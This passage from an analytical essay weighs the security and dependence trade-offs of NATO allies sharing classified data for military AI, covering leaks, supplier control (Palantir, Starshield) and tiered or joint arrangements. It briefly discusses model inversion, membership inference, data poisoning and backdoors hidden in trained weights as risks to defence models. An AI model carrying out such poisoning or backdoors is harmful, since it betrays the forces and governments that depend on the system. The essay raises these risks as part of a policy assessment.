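Three countries that exchange only confirmed tracks would miss a drone that none of them can confirm alone. Sharing raw radar echoes could help them detect it, though the gain would be smaller if the same flock of birds could fool all three radars. Sharing the echoes would also show each partner how sensitive the others' radars are.

Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, said in November 2026 that outdated security rules limited the sharing of classified information and held back NATO's use of AI, according to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and attributes the remarks to a publication called Rapporteur. ПРАЙМ, another Russian state agency, quotes the sentence about outdated rules as Rapporteur's wording in *СМИ* (2026), so Vandier may have put it differently.

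Russia has an interest in making NATO look paralysed, but the reported view fits what Vandier has said elsewhere. In Washington in February, he argued that deterring Russia depends partly on showing that allies can bring new technology into combat as quickly as Moscow, according to Defense One's *NATO innovation chief* (2026). La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026) reported that he presented plans for a combat cloud to all 32 members on 25 November and wants it working in 2027.

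It is unclear from the reported remark which rules he would change. Allies would lose little secrecy by approving a secure cloud faster if the checks stayed equally strict, but they would lose much more by weakening originator control.

### How AI can strain an alliance

Other objections concern relations between allies more than leaks. Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI can make it harder for allies to fight and make decisions together. Only some members will have advanced systems, and they may have to do more of the work and may resent it. NATO had a similar problem over Kosovo in 1999, when few members had enough precision-guided weapons and a small group carried out most of the air campaign.

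AI can also speed up combat until governments have too little time to negotiate a common position. Leaders may distrust a recommendation that nobody can explain, and an enemy can use AI to spread false information that makes allies doubt one another. Public opinion may limit cooperation too. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. That survey is weak evidence of whether people would object to sharing data for a ship detector.

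These risks are good reasons to agree on procedures before a crisis, as Lin-Greenberg recommends, but not to withhold data. A small ally that receives no training data will find it harder to build useful systems, which would widen the gap between states that have AI and those that do not.

### What past leaks suggest

The best-known leaks of allied secrets did not involve AI. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables, some of which recorded private conversations with allied leaders. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a collection that included tens of thousands of British intelligence documents. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group, including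 some on Ukraine's air defences and on discussions inside the South Korean government.

All three were Americans with security clearances, so a ban on foreign readers would not have stopped them. Snowden's case also shows that an ally's secrets can leak through even its strongest partner. But Manning's case supports the critics of wide sharing. After the 2001 attacks, the State Department gave many more people access to its cables through a military network, which Manning later used to copy them. The department cut the network's access to the cables after the leak.

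These cases are a biased sample, because people who publish secrets want others to notice, while spies try to stay hidden. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold Five Eyes intelligence to Russia for more than four years before police arrested him in 2012.

An AI assistant could help such people search faster, but it could also make them easier to catch if it checked permissions and logged every question. Documents will probably remain the easier target, since a spy who can copy a report has little reason to reconstruct it from a model.

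There is much less evidence about attacks on military models. The Thales team reconstructed confidential training data in an official French challenge, and the four poisoning cases in Hershkovitz's memorandum all come from outside defence. Even if no government ever reported a real case of model inversion, membership inference or poisoning against a defence system, the lack of reports would be hard to interpret.

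Suppose each successful attack has a one in ten chance of eventually becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all stay secret is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five attacks, 12 per cent for 20 and 0.5 per cent for 50. A lack of public reports would therefore be good evidence against dozens of successful attacks but weak evidence against a handful. The true chance of an attack becoming public could be far below one in ten, since many of these attacks are hard to notice and victims may keep them secret.

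Attackers have also had few targets. In March 2026, the Pentagon was still discussing whether to let companies train models on classified data, so a lack of breaches before then would be weak evidence that such models will be secure.

### Who should supply the software?

European governments also disagree about whether to trust American suppliers. NATO's contract with Palantir for Maven is worth €480 million, but France and Germany opted out, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026). France is developing its own system, Arcadia, with several suppliers and expects a field-ready version by mid-2027. The French army has tested it in exercises as a replacement for Maven, Webull reported.

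Germany's shortlist for a similar system does not include Palantir, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An unnamed source told Reuters that the shortlisted systems could not match Palantir's but should meet about 80 per cent of Germany's needs within a year. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years.

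Poland chose the opposite course in November 2026. Its $300 million contract with Palantir covers every branch of the armed forces (Udinmwen, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, 2026). Vandier has said that Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir's battlefield AI (The European Conservative, *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*). Richard Barrons, a retired British general, said "it would be crazy to exclude it" (The Star, *Palantir faces growing continental backlash*, 2026).

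A country that expects an attack soon may reasonably prefer the system that works best today, while one that expects to use the software for 20 years may reasonably care more about who controls it. But people often treat three separate fears as one: that a supplier will read a customer's data, that someone will cut off the service, and that the customer cannot inspect what the software does.

Thomas Daum, who leads the German military's cyber defence, called it "simply inconceivable at the moment to grant industry staff access to the national database", according to Reuters' *Germany’s military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026). This objection applies to any supplier whose engineers need to see the data, including a French or German one. A ministry can reduce the risk of supplier staff reading its data by running the software on its own machines with its own cleared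 staff, if it has enough skilled people.

Allies risk being cut off from systems they rely on. In October 2026, Ukraine reported new limits on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered the use of interceptor drones, according to Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*. Elon Musk said the US military set the limits, and President Trump said he had not done it. Further disruptions in November affected the entire front line.

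Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, tried to reassure European customers by saying that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven, as Euronews reported in *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no 'kill switch' after Starlink row* (2026). His claim is plausible for software installed on NATO's own network. NATO can also replace some of Maven's AI models, because the system supports models from other companies, including France's Mistral, as NATO's Joint Warfare Centre explained in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*.

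NATO would still be dependent even without an off switch, because it would need updates and repairs, and because a government can restrict a system by law. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow cruise missiles, known in France as SCALP, but Ukraine could not at first use them inside Russia's recognised borders. As ECFR explains, American export rules covered the mission-planning software and data, so the United States had to approve such strikes.

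Access to the most advanced AI models may be easier to cut off, because users often reach them through the developer's servers. The White House's limits on Mythos 5 affected even parts of the National Security Agency, and allies have no obvious reason to expect better treatment. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, argues that European allies need to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. A ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using the model after a dispute, although it will gradually fall behind newer ones.

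*Europe's answer to Palantir?* (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026) reports that German critics object to Palantir's software because it is a "black box" that users cannot inspect. The US Air Force's new software for operating drones raises the same problem. It is nominally open source, but developers at two European drone makers told ECFR that they could not see the code for substantial parts of it. European forces that adopted it would be unable to check everything it does on their drones.

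A customer that cannot inspect an AI system has to take the supplier's word that it still follows agreed principles. This matters more as American and European policies diverge. ICDS notes that Europeans had assumed American AI weapons would keep to principles both sides accepted, while Washington now prioritises speed.

| Fear | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Being read | Own machines and cleared staff | Hidden functions in the supplier's code |
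| Being cut off | Local copies of the software and weights | Export rules and missing updates |
| Being unable to inspect | Access to the source code | Backdoors in a model's weights |

Sharing fewer reports addresses only the fear that the wrong people will read them. It doesn't help keep a satellite link working or reveal what a program does.

Protecting a data owner can also make its partners more afraid of being cut off. If Norway controls the keys to its encrypted reports, it can stop a partner from opening them, even in the middle of an operation. Ukraine gains similar leverage by keeping its battlefield images on its own platform. Europeans who object to American control over software want protection against being cut off, which their own originator rules deny to others.

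### Compromises and their costs

Few people who worry about dependence want allies to stop sharing data. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) says Europeans have reason to worry but still calls for wider sharing across NATO. A paper from the GLOBSEC US Foundation argues that unmanaged separation between NATO's and the EU's approaches to military AI is a greater danger than competition between them. Several proposals would let allies cooperate without sharing all their data with every other ally.

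One option is tiered sharing, in which closer partners receive more. Corbett and Danoy's interviewees preferred this to a single rule for all allies, because trust and needs vary. Tiering would also limit how many countries could extract a secret from a given model. The main objection is political. One interviewee warned that in a coalition, people find out about the smaller meetings and "trust is lost". An AI assistant could make the tiers more obvious, since two officers could ask the same question and get different answers.

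Allies could instead own the software jointly. ECFR proposes opening the source code to every participating government and putting an independent multinational authority in charge of certification and updates. Its model is Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt while a foundation supports the shared core. Joint ownership would make the software easier to inspect and make it harder for one government to cut off the rest. If the United States refused, the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine would have to build their own system, which ECFR admits would be expensive. Members could also block one another's decisions, and inspecting the source code would not reveal a backdoor in a trained model.

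A cheaper proposal is for allies to keep their national systems but accept one another's security approvals. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, recommends this for trusted EU and NATO systems that handle information at the Restricted level, where repeated checks cause delays. Its members would benefit from fewer checks, but the argument is sound where the standards are equivalent. However, one lenient authority could approve a weak system for everybody. The Atlantic Council proposes basing trust on technical measures that partners can verify. Partners would then have evidence rather than just a promise, although recent attacks on protected processors show that a government hosting the machine may be able to fake that evidence.

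Allies could also share answers instead of data. Norway could run its own model on its sonar recordings and tell Britain only that a particular submarine had left port. Britain would never hold the recordings or the model's weights, and Norway could check each answer before sending it. But Britain could not combine faint signals in Norway's recordings with its own, so both might miss a submarine that the combined recordings would have revealed. Britain would also have to trust a model it could not inspect, and Norway could stop answering at any time.

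How long data stay sensitive should affect whether allies share them. The position of a moving drone may be worthless to an enemy an hour later, while an informant's name can endanger him for decades. A model keeps what it has memorised as long as a copy of the model exists, so it is safer to train on data that soon stop being sensitive. But patterns in the data, such as where drone crews are based, can stay sensitive for longer than any single record.
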